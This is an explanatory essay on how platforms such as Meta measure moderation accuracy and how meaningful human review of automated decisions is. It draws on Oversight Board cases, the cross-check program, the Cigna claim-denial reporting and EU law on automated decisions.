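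Meta's current averages could include a category of removals with only 23% precision. If that category made up 2% of removals and the rest had 91.4% precision, overall precision would be 90%. A sample of 1,000 removals would include about 20 from that category, enough to raise suspicion if anyone looked at them separately. Meta samples content in multiple languages and is confident that the result is representative globally, but that claim is only about the average. Measuring precision separately for 50 languages, to within five points each, would take only about 7,000 reviews if precision were near 90%. The main obstacle is probably finding people who can judge posts in all 50 languages, not paying for the reviews. Measuring prevalence by language would cost much more, because each language would need a sample in the hundreds of thousands.

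#### When AI labels the sample

Meta announced in March 2026 that AI would help it measure prevalence, starting with its next reports. In a Pinterest paper, *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) combine machine-assisted sampling with labels from a large language model, because violations are rare and human labels are expensive. Cheaper labels allow larger samples, which would make it easier to find brief failures and problems in small groups.

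If a platform uses the same kind of model to remove posts and to assess what is left, the assessment can miss the same violations that enforcement missed. Suppose 100 of every 100,000 views are of violating content and the model can't recognise 30 of them. Enforcement with the model prevents 50 of the other 70, so 50 violating views remain. Human labellers who judged correctly would measure a prevalence of 0.05%. The model would detect only the 20 it can recognise, giving an estimate of 0.02%. Wei and colleagues warn against relying solely on classifiers because classifier mistakes bias the estimate.

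In its report for the first half of 2026, Meta put the prevalence of adult nudity on Facebook at 0.07–0.08%, down from 0.10–0.11% two quarters earlier, and credited language models that closed gaps in enforcement. Meta was also due to start using AI to measure prevalence in that report, which could have affected the figure. The improvement may well be real. Measured prevalence of violent and graphic content rose on both services over the same period, so AI labels did not push every figure down. To separate a real decline from the effect of the new measurement method, Meta could publish a comparison of how people and the model labeled the same views.

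Such a comparison needs a large sample. If people checked 3,000 views that the model had labelled harmless and found no violations, then by the rule of three the upper bound on the rate of missed violations would still be 0.1%, which is higher than the measured prevalence of nudity. Lowering that bound to 0.01% would take 30,000 checks that found no violations. AI can reduce human labelling, but a platform can't validate it for rare violations with a few hundred spot checks.

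### Who checks the sampler?

The Oversight Board called for regular sampling audits in one of its earliest cases, which concerned a breast cancer picture from Brazil. The user posted it in October 2020 for a month-long awareness campaign. Meta, then called Facebook, restored it only in early December, after the campaign had ended, and learned of the mistake only because the Board had selected the case. Meta argued that the Board should drop the case because the post was back up, and that it didn't matter whether software or a person had removed it. The Board disagreed. In its decision, *Breast cancer symptoms and nudity*, it asked Meta to "continuously analyze a statistically representative sample of automated content removal decisions", reverse any mistakes and learn from them. It also asked Meta to publish how many automated removals it made under each rule and what share of them human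 reviewers later reversed.

In its February 2021 response, Meta disputed the Board's view that the software had failed to recognise the words "Breast Cancer". According to Meta, the software did take text into account, but it had encountered few posts of this kind, and some users added the same words to pornographic pictures to evade detection. The company promised better training data and more human review of uncertain cases. It did not respond separately to the recommendation on sampling audits. The Oversight Board later noted that Meta had addressed it within its answer about improving detection, and rated the response as not comprehensive.

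The issue returned when Meta removed a video on breast self-examination nine years after a user in Spain had posted it in 2014. Meta again reversed its decision after the Board raised the case. The Oversight Board's *Breast Self-Exam* records that, by then, Meta had described sampling audits as work it already did but had published nothing to demonstrate this. The Oversight Board (2026) counted 47 of 315 recommendations with this status in August 2025. Meta's precision figures, which began that December, partly provide what the Board wanted but still don't report automated removals separately.

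A general audit might not have found the breast cancer problem. At the end of 2021, Instagram was acting on nearly 3.8 million items a month for adult nudity. If 2,500 of those had been wrongful removals of this kind, the number that Meta's later fix helped send to human review in 30 days, a random sample of 1,000 would have included fewer than one of them on average. Monthly samples of that size would have included only about eight in a year, and someone would still have had to notice what they had in common. A case brought by a single user can reveal a weak spot, and sampling that spot directly is more efficient than a general audit. For example, the company could review nudity removals in which the picture contains medical terms.

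#### Auditing the numbers without auditing the labels

Meta has also invited outsiders to assess its statistics. Its *An Independent Report on How We Measure Content Moderation* (2019) introduced the findings of an advisory group with experts in measurement, statistics, criminology and governance. In 2022, the accounting firm EY conducted a more formal review of the enforcement report for the last quarter of 2021. Sarang's *Community Standards Enforcement Report Assessment Results* presents this review as a response to the principle that "no company should grade its own homework". EY had access to dozens of employees and the data it requested, and it inspected records, recalculated figures and interviewed staff. It judged Meta's controls by a framework that companies also use for financial reporting. According to Meta (2022), one of these controls was to compute each metric at least twice,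 by separate methods, and compare the results.

EY concluded that Meta's metrics were "fairly stated, in all material respects", but it explicitly gave no assurance about how Meta identified or labelled violating content. If labellers had wrongly marked half of the harmless posts in a sample as violating, Meta could still have calculated prevalence correctly from those labels and received the same opinion. EY also cautioned that different acceptable measurement techniques can produce materially different results. None of the measures EY examined directly estimated how many removals were correct, because Meta did not publish precision at the time. Meta committed in 2022 to report on the accuracy of its decisions, and published its first global precision figures more than three years later.

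Barnett's review of YouTube, which Google commissioned and paid for, has a similar gap. Barnett, a statistician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, did not evaluate the classifier or the quality of the reviewers' judgments, and he had no access to the underlying data. He endorsed the method wholeheartedly and made sensible suggestions, such as comparing the 90-day averages with shorter ones to detect rapid changes. His conclusion misstates the violation rate as about 0.01%, although his own table gives 0.18%. The sampling mathematics is sound, but his review provides little independent evidence that the labels were right.

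The DSA requires the largest platforms to pay for an independent audit of their compliance at least once a year, but it is vague about the numbers an auditor would need to check. Wei and colleagues point out that Article 15 requires indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of automated tools without defining accuracy or specifying whose judgment counts as correct. They argue that platforms should report precision and recall. The common template now has fields for both, but YouTube used it to report its implausible recall figure. An audit that only confirmed that a company had filled in the form would not have caught the problem.

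Checking the labels would take relatively little work, at least for precision. An auditor could draw 1,000 removals at random and have its own reviewers judge them against the platform's rules without seeing the company's labels. At 130 posts a day, one person could do this in about eight working days, though second opinions and translators might extend that to a few weeks. EY had the access to do something like this in 2022, but its examination did not cover labelling.

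## What do higher levels of review add, and whose cases reach them?

Even careful auditors would disagree about some posts in their sample, because what a post means can depend on local politics or on who is speaking. Platforms send some of these cases to escalation tiers, levels of review with more time, expertise or authority than the one below. Much of the public information about Meta's tiers comes from the Oversight Board's *Policy advisory opinion on Meta’s cross-check program* (December 2022), which relies heavily on what the company told the Board.

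### From software to the Oversight Board

| Tier | Who decides | What they have to go on | Time | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated action | Software | The post and data about it | Almost none | Remove the post, leave it up or send it to a person |
| Front-line review | Contracted reviewers | The post and the general rules | Under four minutes a post on average | Keep or remove the post under the general rules |
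| Regional Market Team | Employees and contractors who know the language and the country | Local context as well | A target of 12 to 120 hours for posts by listed accounts | Clear any post and remove most, but not those of listed accounts |
| Early Response Team | Policy specialists | Translations and context from the regional team | No fixed limit known | Remove any post, make exceptions, apply specialist rules |
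| Senior staff | Subject experts with the policy, communications and legal teams, sometimes Meta's top leadership | Views from across the company | No fixed limit known | Settle the case for Meta |
| Oversight Board | Independent members | Outside experts, public comments and Meta's answers to questions | 86 days in the case below | Overrule Meta on the post and recommend wider changes |

The front-line figure assumes an eight-hour day at the 2021 pace of about 130 posts. The regional team's target covers the whole wait for a verdict, and a post presumably spends most of that time in a queue.

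A higher level of review can have more authority without having more local knowledge. The Early Response Team could make exceptions that the regional team could not, but in 2022 it had no language or regional expertise of its own, so it relied on translations from the team whose verdict it was checking.

Meta must follow the Oversight Board's ruling on a post and assess whether it can treat identical posts in a similar context the same way. It must also respond to the Board's wider recommendations, but it does not have to follow them.

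### A speech about hanging officials

In May 2023, a small Urdu-language news outlet in Pakistan posted a ten-minute video on Facebook of a politician addressing parliament. He compared the country's crisis to a supposed ancient Egyptian custom of sacrificing people to control the Nile's flooding. Meta's *Reporting on Pakistani Parliament Speech* (2024) quotes him as saying that conditions would not improve unless 50 generals, 50 politicians, 50 judges and 50 bureaucrats were hanged. Users shared the post about 20,000 times.

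Between June and September, Meta's software flagged the video 45 times as a possible violation, but front-line reviewers looked at only two of the resulting reports, according to the Oversight Board's *Reporting on Pakistani Parliament Speech* (2024). The first reviewer found no violation. The second decided that the post broke the rule against inciting violence, and Meta would probably have removed it from an ordinary account. But the outlet's account was part of cross-check, Meta's extra review for selected accounts, so the video stayed up and eventually went to policy and subject experts.

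The experts cleared the post because Meta's rules allow threats in posts that aim to inform people about them, and a news outlet had posted this one. They also judged the threat to be rhetorical, given the comparison with a myth and the politician's wider complaints about corruption and the treatment of his home province, Balochistan. Front-line reviewers had internal guidance on the exception for informing people, but Meta made the judgment about rhetoric only after escalation. At under four minutes a post, a front-line reviewer may not have watched the whole speech.

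Meta then referred the case to the Oversight Board, which consulted linguistic and cultural experts, asked the company 18 questions and agreed with its decision to leave the post up. The Board said that protecting such speech before an election was fundamental, but it ruled in April 2024, eight weeks after Pakistan voted. The delay did little harm because the post had stayed up. If Meta had removed it, a ruling in the outlet's favour would have come too late to matter for the election.

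More time and expertise did not produce agreement. Khan (2024), writing for a Pakistani rights group in *Digital Rights Foundation Public Comment on Oversight Board Case 2023-038-FB-MR*, argued that Meta should have taken the video down. A higher tier may find facts that a lower one missed, but sometimes it only has more authority to settle a disputed judgment.

The video got this attention because of who posted it. The 45 flags and the two reviewers' disagreement would not necessarily have brought it to an expert. Meta requires several reviews of some posts before a final decision, depending on factors such as views and potential harm, but the additional reviews are not necessarily better informed. The Oversight Board's *New Decision Highlights Lack of Clarity Around Rules on Content* concerns a post accusing someone of blasphemy, an accusation that can endanger a person's life in Pakistan.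 Users reported the post repeatedly, and several reviewers left it up, although Meta's internal guidance covered such accusations. Internal experts found the violation only after a Meta system called HERO had picked out the post, apparently once it had gone viral.

### Rules that only specialists can apply

Some of Meta's rules are "escalation-only", so specialist teams can apply them but front-line reviewers cannot, because the decision needs context that the post does not supply. In 2022, the ban on violent threats against law enforcement officials was one of these rules. A front-line reviewer who saw such a threat could remove it only if it also broke a general rule. Otherwise the post stayed up unless a person or another system brought it to a specialist.

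Suppose 1,000 posts break an escalation-only rule, which front-line reviewers are not allowed to apply. If 20 of those posts reach specialists, who judge them all correctly, precision is 100% but recall is 2%. Better training for front-line reviewers would help only if it taught them which posts to escalate. A sampling audit would also miss the other 980 posts if the people labelling the sample could use only the general rules.

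Meta told the Board that it restricts these rules because the quality and consistency of decisions had suffered when larger groups of reviewers applied rules that depend on context. Letting all reviewers apply them would therefore catch more violations but also cause more wrongful removals. Setting a classifier's threshold involves the same trade-off, but here Meta makes it by deciding which staff may use a rule.

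A post also has to be escalated to get an exception. Specialists can leave up a post that breaks a rule if it is newsworthy or if removing it would defeat the rule's purpose. In a case about a documentary by Voice of America's Urdu service, a majority of the Oversight Board (2024) held that Meta should have made such an exception. The film broke Meta's rules by identifying children whom abusers had murdered in the 1990s, but the majority thought the public interest in reporting on child abuse outweighed the possible harm.

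In 2022, cross-check sent only about 0.01% of the content that Meta had marked for enforcement to reviewers who could apply the specialist rules and exceptions. Meta was making around 100 million enforcement attempts a day, so this was roughly 10,000 posts a day. Because cross-check starts only after software or a reviewer has found a violation, it can prevent a post's removal but does little to find threats prohibited solely by an escalation-only rule.

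### Extra review for selected accounts

Meta created cross-check to prevent what it considered the riskiest wrongful removals. If someone on the cross-check list posts something that software or a reviewer judges to be a violation, Meta leaves the post up until more people have looked at it. The post can go through five reviews in all, and the first reviewer who can remove it is on the Early Response Team.

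The Board first learned of the program in 2021, when it asked whether Meta had treated Donald Trump's accounts differently from others. The *Wall Street Journal* revealed more when it published documents from Frances Haugen, and the Board complained that Meta had "not been fully forthcoming". Meta then asked the Board to review the program. The company fully answered 58 of the Board's 74 questions but withheld the names on the list, citing users' privacy.

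#### How accounts got on the list

Meta listed accounts under six headings:

- government and civic figures
- people involved in major world events
- media, businesses and creators, including advertisers
- accounts that had suffered many wrongful removals
- accounts that posed a legal risk
- accounts whose content was already under review

Meta also considered how senior an executive would have to deal with the fallout from a mistake. The highest sensitivity level meant that a complaint would reach the chief executive or the chief operating officer.

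A dedicated team made sure that all eligible government officials were on the list. Meta had no comprehensive system for including journalists and human rights defenders, whose inclusion depended on scattered decisions by individual staff. About 42% of the posts in list-based review came from the United States or Canada, which had only 9% of Facebook's monthly users. That gap could have several causes, but Meta also acknowledged that it listed some businesses, media organisations and creators based on how much they spent or earned on its services. The Board's conclusion that cross-check mainly served business interests seems fair.

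#### How long posts stayed up

Posts by listed accounts waited more than five days on average for a final decision. The average was about 12 days in the United States and 17 in Afghanistan and Syria, and one post waited 222 days. Everyone could see and share these posts during the wait, and Meta told the Board that posts get most of their views soon after they go up. The Board cites press reports that the Brazilian footballer Neymar posted intimate images of another person without consent, and that they drew 56 million views before Meta removed them more than a day later. Meta blamed the delay on a backlog. It did not disable his account, the normal penalty.

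The order of the reviews also favoured leaving posts up, because the process ended as soon as one reviewer found no violation. Suppose each reviewer wrongly finds violations in 10% of harmless posts and misses 10% of violating ones, and that reviewers' mistakes are independent. With one extra review, Meta would remove 10% of the harmless posts it had flagged and leave up 10% of the violating ones. With two, it would remove only 1% of the harmless posts but leave up 19% of the violating ones. Each added tier reduces wrongful removals and increases missed violations. Meta told the Board that it generally preferred this balance for cross-checked content because of "the perception of censorship".

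#### Posts that nobody got round to

In late 2021, Meta began extending cross-check to users who were not on the list. A ranking algorithm picks out flagged posts that are sensitive, likely to spread widely or likely to have been flagged by mistake, and Meta delays their removal so that a regional team can check them. In 2022, the regional teams had to review posts from listed accounts first. If they did not reach an unlisted user's post within two to four days, Meta carried out the original decision without a second review.

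Many of those decisions were probably wrong. When reviewers did reach a post from an unlisted user, they found no violation in about 80% of cases in early 2022 and about 70% that spring. If the posts that ran out of time were similar, every 1,000 of them included 700 to 800 wrongful removals. The true number may have been lower, because reviewers presumably started with the posts most likely to be mistakes. Still, Meta removed these posts without the additional review it had identified them as needing.

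For listed accounts, the share of posts that the extra review cleared ranged from 30% to 90% over the year. Meta used this overturn rate to measure how well cross-check worked, but the rate shows only how often later reviewers disagreed with the first decision, perhaps because it was wrong or perhaps because they wanted to avoid upsetting an important business partner. The Board found no evidence that Meta tracked whether cross-check decisions were more accurate than ordinary ones. Meta could test this by having people judge a random sample of the posts again without knowing who posted them.

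Outside cross-check, some accounts had stronger protection because software automatically blocked enforcement of a particular rule against them. Meta calls these blocks technical corrections and applied about 1,000 a day in 2022, mainly involving rules on spam and impersonation. In earlier years, teams had added blocks without coordinating, so some accounts escaped many kinds of enforcement although nobody had decided they should.

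### What Meta changed

The Board made 32 recommendations on cross-check. Meta committed to carrying out 11 in full and 15 in part, said it would study one and rejected five. It agreed to separate accounts listed for human rights reasons from those listed for business reasons, but only "wherever possible". The Board also asked Meta not to leave severe violations up during review. Meta promised full implementation and explained that it already removed some extremely severe content immediately, so a commitment "in full" could mean continuing an existing practice while looking for ways to extend it.

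Meta refused to mark listed accounts publicly or to tell people who reported a post that special procedures applied. It argued that this would make the accounts targets and encourage abuse of the system, which is a plausible concern about named accounts. Meta also refused to publish how many views violating posts gained while they waited for review, which would have been the most direct measure of the harm the delays did. The concern about named accounts does not justify withholding that total.

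The delays seem to have become much shorter. According to the Oversight Board's *Q2 2023 Transparency Report*, Meta reported that it had cleared the backlog for listed accounts. It also reported that, for 90% of the jobs created in the first half of 2023, it had cut the time to resolution by 96% compared with the previous half-year. A cut of that size would reduce a five-day wait to about five hours. The figure is Meta's own and leaves out the other 10% of jobs, which may include the longest waits. Meta had also told the Board that it would consider letting listed accounts' posts time out during surges, as it already did with other users' posts. This would shorten the queue without anyone reviewing more posts.

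### How far can a few cases reach?

Users submitted 193,137 cases to the Board in the last quarter of 2022, and the Board published five case decisions, according to the Oversight Board's *Q4 2022 transparency report*. That is about one decision for every 39,000 submissions, and some decisions concern cases that Meta refers, such as the Pakistani speech. About a third of the content in cross-check in May and June 2022 could not reach the Board at all, as the Board noted when it published its opinion. Verfassungsblog's *Articulating Legitimacy through Policy Recommendations* (2022) objects that the Board criticised Meta for design choices that its own structure repeats. Like cross-check, the Board gives a tiny number of chosen posts far more attention than the rest can get.

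Moderation software does not follow precedent, so someone at Meta has to turn a ruling into a new rule, better training data or clearer instructions before it affects anyone else's posts. Precedent, the usual defence of such a small caseload, therefore applies less well here than to a supreme court, which can hear few cases because lower courts follow its reasoning in the others.

This has sometimes worked, as when the breast cancer case helped send 2,500 more posts to human review in 30 days. After a case about a Russian poem, Meta added to its public rules the exception for posts that raise awareness of threats. Turner (2026), in *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*, also credits the Board's guidance for changes in what Meta tells users when it removes content that a government reported as breaking local law. Over one year, notification rates rose by 9% on Facebook and 16% on Instagram.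 Turner was writing for Meta, which has an interest in presenting its oversight as effective, but the changes are specific and affect many more people than the original cases did.

These improvements are still small next to the number of mistakes. Meta reported 16.2 million false positives on Instagram in the third quarter of 2025, so it would need about 2,000 improvements the size of the breast cancer one to deal with a month's errors. The comparison is rough, because the two figures are more than two years apart and some of the 2,500 posts may have broken a rule. By the end of 2025, Meta had responded to 326 recommendations, many of them about transparency or the wording of rules. A precedent can fix one recurring mistake, and the Board may well choose mistakes that matter more than most, but a precedent cannot replace a general improvement in the software or front-line review.

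Even a ruling the Board has repeated may not reach front-line reviewers. In the Pakistani case, the Board cited its earlier decisions on a protest slogan in Iran and on other figurative threats. It had already recommended that Meta give reviewers precise guidance on telling exaggeration from a real threat. In April 2024, it again found that Meta's public rules did not explain how to tell the two apart. It made no new recommendations in the case and only urged Meta to move faster on an earlier one about measuring its work during elections.

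Meta's records are a poor guide to what its promises have achieved. In its review of the second half of 2025, Meta classed 21 open items as complete, 49 as in progress and 17 as long-term work, and planned no further updates on two others. It marked some items complete without meeting the Board's tests. One recommendation was to give researchers who had used CrowdTangle, a discontinued tool for tracking posts, access to its replacement within three weeks of applying. The Board wanted a list showing that at least 75% had got access in time. Meta declined to share the list, citing privacy, and marked the item complete. For a related recommendation, the test was a survey in which at least 75% of researchers said they could reasonably continue their work with the new tool. Meta mentioned user feedback and a public log of changes, but no survey, and also marked that item complete.

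## When is a human review only nominal?

A human review is nominal when it has no real chance of changing the outcome. Front-line reviewers at Meta, for example, can't make an exception for a newsworthy post, so their review is nominal if news value is the post's only defence. Other reviewers can overrule the software but see too little of the case, or have too little time with it, to know when they should.

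Punzi, Pellungrini and colleagues (2024), in *AI, Meet Human*, a survey of systems that combine human and machine decisions, describe oversight in a way that helps make this definition more exact. They treat the overseer as a function:

ρ(x, y, z) → accept or reject

A human review is nominal if the reviewer, whatever their expertise, accepts the software's decision on practically every post or other case, so that wrong decisions are approved along with right ones. The same person can review one kind of case properly and another only nominally.

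Wagner (2019), in *Liable, but Not in Control*, calls such an arrangement quasi-automation, in which people serve as "a basic rubber-stamping mechanism in an otherwise completely automated decision-making system". He gives Facebook as one example, arguing that its moderators had only seconds for each post, that one algorithm chose what they saw while another checked their verdicts for consistency, and that Facebook employed them partly to suggest that people were in control. The claim about Facebook's motives is a guess, and Wagner accepts that moderators may also have done work that software could not yet do. The two reviewers who disagreed about the Pakistani politician's speech were clearly doing more than approving automated decisions.

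The software may be right nearly every time, even when the human review is only nominal. But when the software is wrong, the review won't reveal the mistake, and the organisation can still claim that a person decided.

### What a reviewer needs

*Humans in the loop* (Wagner, Kuebler and Zalnieriute, 2025) examines what options, information and time reviewers get, and how much liability they carry. Wagner's earlier paper lists seven criteria, including training and psychological support. To affect the outcome, a reviewer needs at least authority, the relevant facts, enough time, competence and the freedom to disagree without penalty.

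A reviewer can have formal authority to overrule an automated system but lack it in practice. Wagner describes border police who receive computer-generated leads about air passengers. Officers may be free to ignore a lead, but Wagner thinks they are very unlikely to, partly because the police use searches based on these leads to test the system's predictions. He relies partly on conversations with people who know the field, so we can't tell from his evidence how often officers ignore leads.

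The software often misses some of the relevant facts. A reviewer who saw the nipples in the breast cancer picture but not the words above them would probably have agreed that it was nudity.

Competence means knowing the subject, the language and how the software tends to fail. Wagner points out that automated driving systems make different mistakes from human drivers, such as misidentifying an object, and that people find these mistakes hard to predict. A moderator who has seen only human mistakes may look for the wrong ones.

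A review process can penalize disagreement with the software without anyone reprimanding the reviewer. Suppose a reviewer has 50 seconds per case and can accept the software's decision with one click, but must write a justification that takes four minutes to overrule it. Each disagreement then takes the time allotted for almost five cases. A performance score that counts agreement with the software as correct would discourage disagreement even more directly.

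### Seconds per case

Time is the easiest of these conditions to check. In a seven-hour working day, a reviewer with 500 cases has about 50 seconds for each, and one with 2,000 has under 13. That time has to cover opening the case, reading it, finding the right rule and recording a verdict. The same arithmetic applies to someone who approves an AI agent's actions one by one.

Meta's reviewers averaged roughly 130 items a day in 2021, but Wagner cites a report that moderators in the Philippines handled thousands. Both figures could be right, because the report is about four years older and a picture takes less time to judge than a long video.

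The time a reviewer needs depends on the case. Thirteen seconds may be plenty for an obviously pornographic photograph, but nobody can watch a ten-minute speech in 50 seconds. Extra time also won't help a reviewer who doesn't understand the language.

People who step in only when something goes wrong can also run out of time. According to studies that Wagner cites, drivers of partly automated cars need around 10 seconds to regain basic control and 30 to 40 seconds to regain adequate control. If the car gives them five seconds' warning, they are unlikely to prevent an accident.

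### 300,000 denials in two months

American health insurance provides a well-documented but disputed example. Many states require an insurer's doctors to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. In March 2023, the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on Cigna, which covers or administers health plans for 18 million people, in *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*.

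Cigna drew up a list, known as PxDx (for "procedure-to-diagnosis"), of the tests and treatments it accepted for particular illnesses. Software compared claims with the list and sent mismatches to the company's doctors, called medical directors, for denial. Former employees said the directors signed these denials in batches without opening the patients' files. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one former Cigna doctor said.

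Internal documents showed more than 300,000 denials over two months in 2022, with doctors spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. At that speed, 300,000 denials take about 100 hours. At five minutes each, they would have taken 25,000 hours, which is about 85 doctors working seven hours a day for two months. Alan Muney, the former executive whose team created the system, said that reviewing each denial manually would have meant hiring many more medical directors.

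The medical directors had the formal authority to approve a claim and presumably the competence to judge one, but they lacked time and information, according to former employees. Cigna also sent them a monthly scorecard showing how many PxDx cases they had handled. Howrigon, another former executive, told ProPublica that Cigna knew many patients would pay the bill rather than appeal. The company expected only 5% to appeal.

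One denial was for a $350 blood test that confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. The medical director who signed the letter had denied roughly 60,000 claims in one month. Cigna eventually paid after an independent reviewer found the test medically necessary. This case doesn't show how many other denials were wrong. Muney maintained that the system merely gave Cigna a cheap way to identify the claims it had a right to deny. If the list was nearly always right, reading the files would have changed few outcomes. But the signatures could not show whether the list was right, because the doctors had not opened the files.

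Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". In a lawsuit brought by patients, its lawyers said in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025) that medical directors reviewed the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before approving a denial. They also called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate but did not give another.

The judge let part of the lawsuit continue. Cigna's health plans promised that a medical director would decide whether treatment was medically necessary, and Cigna argued that it kept this promise because doctors used the algorithm. The US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) rejected an interpretation that would let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". The judge added that doctors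 who spent 1.2 seconds on a request allegedly could not even oversee the algorithm.

At that stage, the judge had to take the patients' factual allegations as true. His order therefore helps clarify what the promise of a doctor's decision means, but it doesn't establish what Cigna's doctors did. The case was still open in August 2026, with two named plaintiffs. In their *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), the parties proposed a schedule running to March 2027 for filing arguments on whether it can proceed as a class action.

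### What counts as human involvement in law

The EU's main rule is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions, which require safeguards, cover decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent.

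Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, which gives companies a reason to add a person. If any human involvement were enough to avoid the rule, a company could just have someone click "confirm". An expert witness told Canadian legislators, in testimony published on openparliament.ca, that much rubber-stamping was really done to evade regulation. The witness described the human part as someone looking over the result for three to five seconds.

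European data protection regulators tried to close this loophole in guidance that Wagner quotes, which says human oversight has to be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the available data. Someone who signs off on a decision without being able to open the file would not meet this standard.

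The Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied similar reasoning to Uber in April 2023. Uber had deactivated drivers' accounts for alleged fraud without personal contact, according to *April 2023*, WageIndicator's summary of one of the rulings. *Uber judgment*, an analysis by the law firm BDK Advokati, adds that Uber called the deactivations final. Uber argued that there was a human in the loop. Eurofound (2023), the EU agency for living and working conditions, reports that the court found the human reviews were only a symbolic act. The court also ruled that Uber could not cite trade secrets to withhold information that drivers needed to understand the decisions.

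On the same day, the court ruled on Ola, another ride-hailing company. WageIndicator records that drivers had asked about Ola's fraud probability score, their "earning profile" and how the company allocated rides. Across the Uber and Ola cases, the court treated several such processes as automated decisions, including calculating fraud scores, although a fraud score is not itself a dismissal.

The EU's Court of Justice reached a similar conclusion in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. The agency calculates how likely a person is to repay a loan, and a bank then decides whether to lend. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led to a refusal almost every time. The Court of Justice held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. A company therefore can't avoid Article 22 just by having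 a person make the final decision, if the software's output largely determines the result.

By this logic, a moderation classifier's score could count as the decision if reviewers almost always followed it. It is less clear which moderation decisions affect people enough for Article 22 to apply. Suspending an account that provides someone's income resembles Uber's deactivations much more than removing a single post does. The DSA allows automated moderation but requires qualified staff to supervise decisions on users' complaints.

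Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. Organisations that use such a system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. The Act does not set a minimum review time per case or the share of errors an overseer should catch.

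These duties were due to take effect in August 2026, but an amending law has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026). Content moderation is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses.

### How to detect a nominal review

Anyone who wants to know whether reviews are real might start with the override rate, the share of the software's decisions that reviewers reverse. Wagner argues that if a reviewer only very rarely disagrees with the machine, they probably have too little agency. This is a useful warning sign, but a low rate proves nothing by itself, because it also depends on how often the software is wrong:

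override rate = e × c + (1 − e) × f

Here e is the software's error rate, c is the share of its mistakes that the reviewer reverses, and f is the share of its correct decisions that the reviewer reverses. Three very different reviewers can have the same override rate. In this invented example, each reviewer reverses 20 of the 1,000 decisions they check, or 2%.

| Reviewer | Mistakes by the software | Mistakes reversed | Correct decisions reversed | Wrong decisions after review |
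|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful reviewer, good software | 20 | 18 | 2 | 4 |
| Nearly nominal reviewer, poor software | 200 | 20 | 0 | 180 |
| Reviewer who reverses decisions at random, poor software | 200 | 4 | 16 | 212 |

The third reviewer ends up with more wrong decisions than the software made. A manager who set a minimum override rate to prove that reviews were real would encourage this behaviour. As with Meta's cross-check program, a high override rate doesn't prove that reviewers are right.

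Decision times are better evidence that a review was nominal than that it was real. Someone who decides a case faster than anyone could read it has not really reviewed it, but someone who takes five minutes may have read it carefully or been talking to a colleague. Averages can also hide nominal reviews. A reviewer who approves 90 cases in one second each and spends eight minutes on each of ten others averages 49 seconds, about the same as someone who gives every case 50 seconds. It therefore helps to check the times for individual cases and whether the reviewer opened the relevant material.

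#### Planting errors

The most direct way to test whether a review is only nominal is to plant errors. The organisation mixes cases with known answers into the queue, attaches a wrong decision to each and counts how many the reviewer reverses. Airport security software similarly inserts fake images of weapons into X-ray scans of luggage.

The override rate obscures c, the share of the software's errors that a reviewer reverses, but c can be estimated by planting errors among the cases. If a reviewer reverses 45 of 50 planted errors, the estimate is 90%, with a margin of error of about eight percentage points. If they reverse none, the rule of three puts the upper bound on c at about 6%. The test also needs cases that the software decided correctly, because otherwise a reviewer who reversed everything would get a perfect score.

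Errors planted to test reviewers have to resemble the software's real ones. Reviewers may easily spot a holiday photograph labelled as terrorism and still miss coded hate speech. An organisation can plant only the kinds of mistake it already knows about. People also tend to miss more errors when errors are rare, so a queue with many planted errors can make reviewers look more attentive than they normally are.

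#### Hiding the software's verdict

Reviewers with enough time and authority may still agree too readily with an automated decision because of automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's suggestion over other evidence. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested this with a simulated flight task in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999). When a mostly reliable computer aid failed to alert participants to an event, they missed it more often than people without one, even though the instruments showed the event correctly.

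A platform can measure this influence by giving the same posts to two groups of reviewers and hiding the software's verdict from one group. Suppose the software has marked all the posts for removal. If reviewers who see this remove 85% of them and those who don't remove 60%, seeing the verdict raised the removal rate by 25 percentage points. The software may have drawn attention to real violations, so the increase isn't necessarily harmful. To find out, the platform would have to compare both groups' decisions with careful expert judgments.

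### Can a reviewer make a bad system look acceptable?

Ben Green, in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), argues that requiring human oversight can do harm. He compared what 41 policies require of people with research on how people use algorithms. He concluded that people mostly can't meet these requirements, such as reliably spotting an algorithm's mistakes. The policies therefore legitimise flawed systems, because officials can justify a questionable algorithm by pointing to the person who supervises it.

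Green would require an agency, before using an algorithm, to show that it suits the decision and to provide evidence that the planned form of oversight works. The public would then review the plan and approve or reject it. A comparable rule would have required Cigna to test whether doctors could catch the list's mistakes at the intended speed.

The moderation record supports Green's demand for evidence more than his pessimism about reviewers. In 2022, Meta's regional teams cleared most of the flagged posts they rechecked from unlisted users, so they were not just approving decisions by the software or the front line. But they had local knowledge, the authority to clear a post and far fewer cases than the front line. People's ability to oversee software seems to depend heavily on such conditions, so a general rule that "a human must review" is too vague to be much use.

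#### Who gets the blame

A nominal reviewer can also take the blame when a system fails. Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone" in her 2019 article *Moral Crumple Zones*. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame for a failure and protects the technology and the organisation behind it, despite having had limited control.

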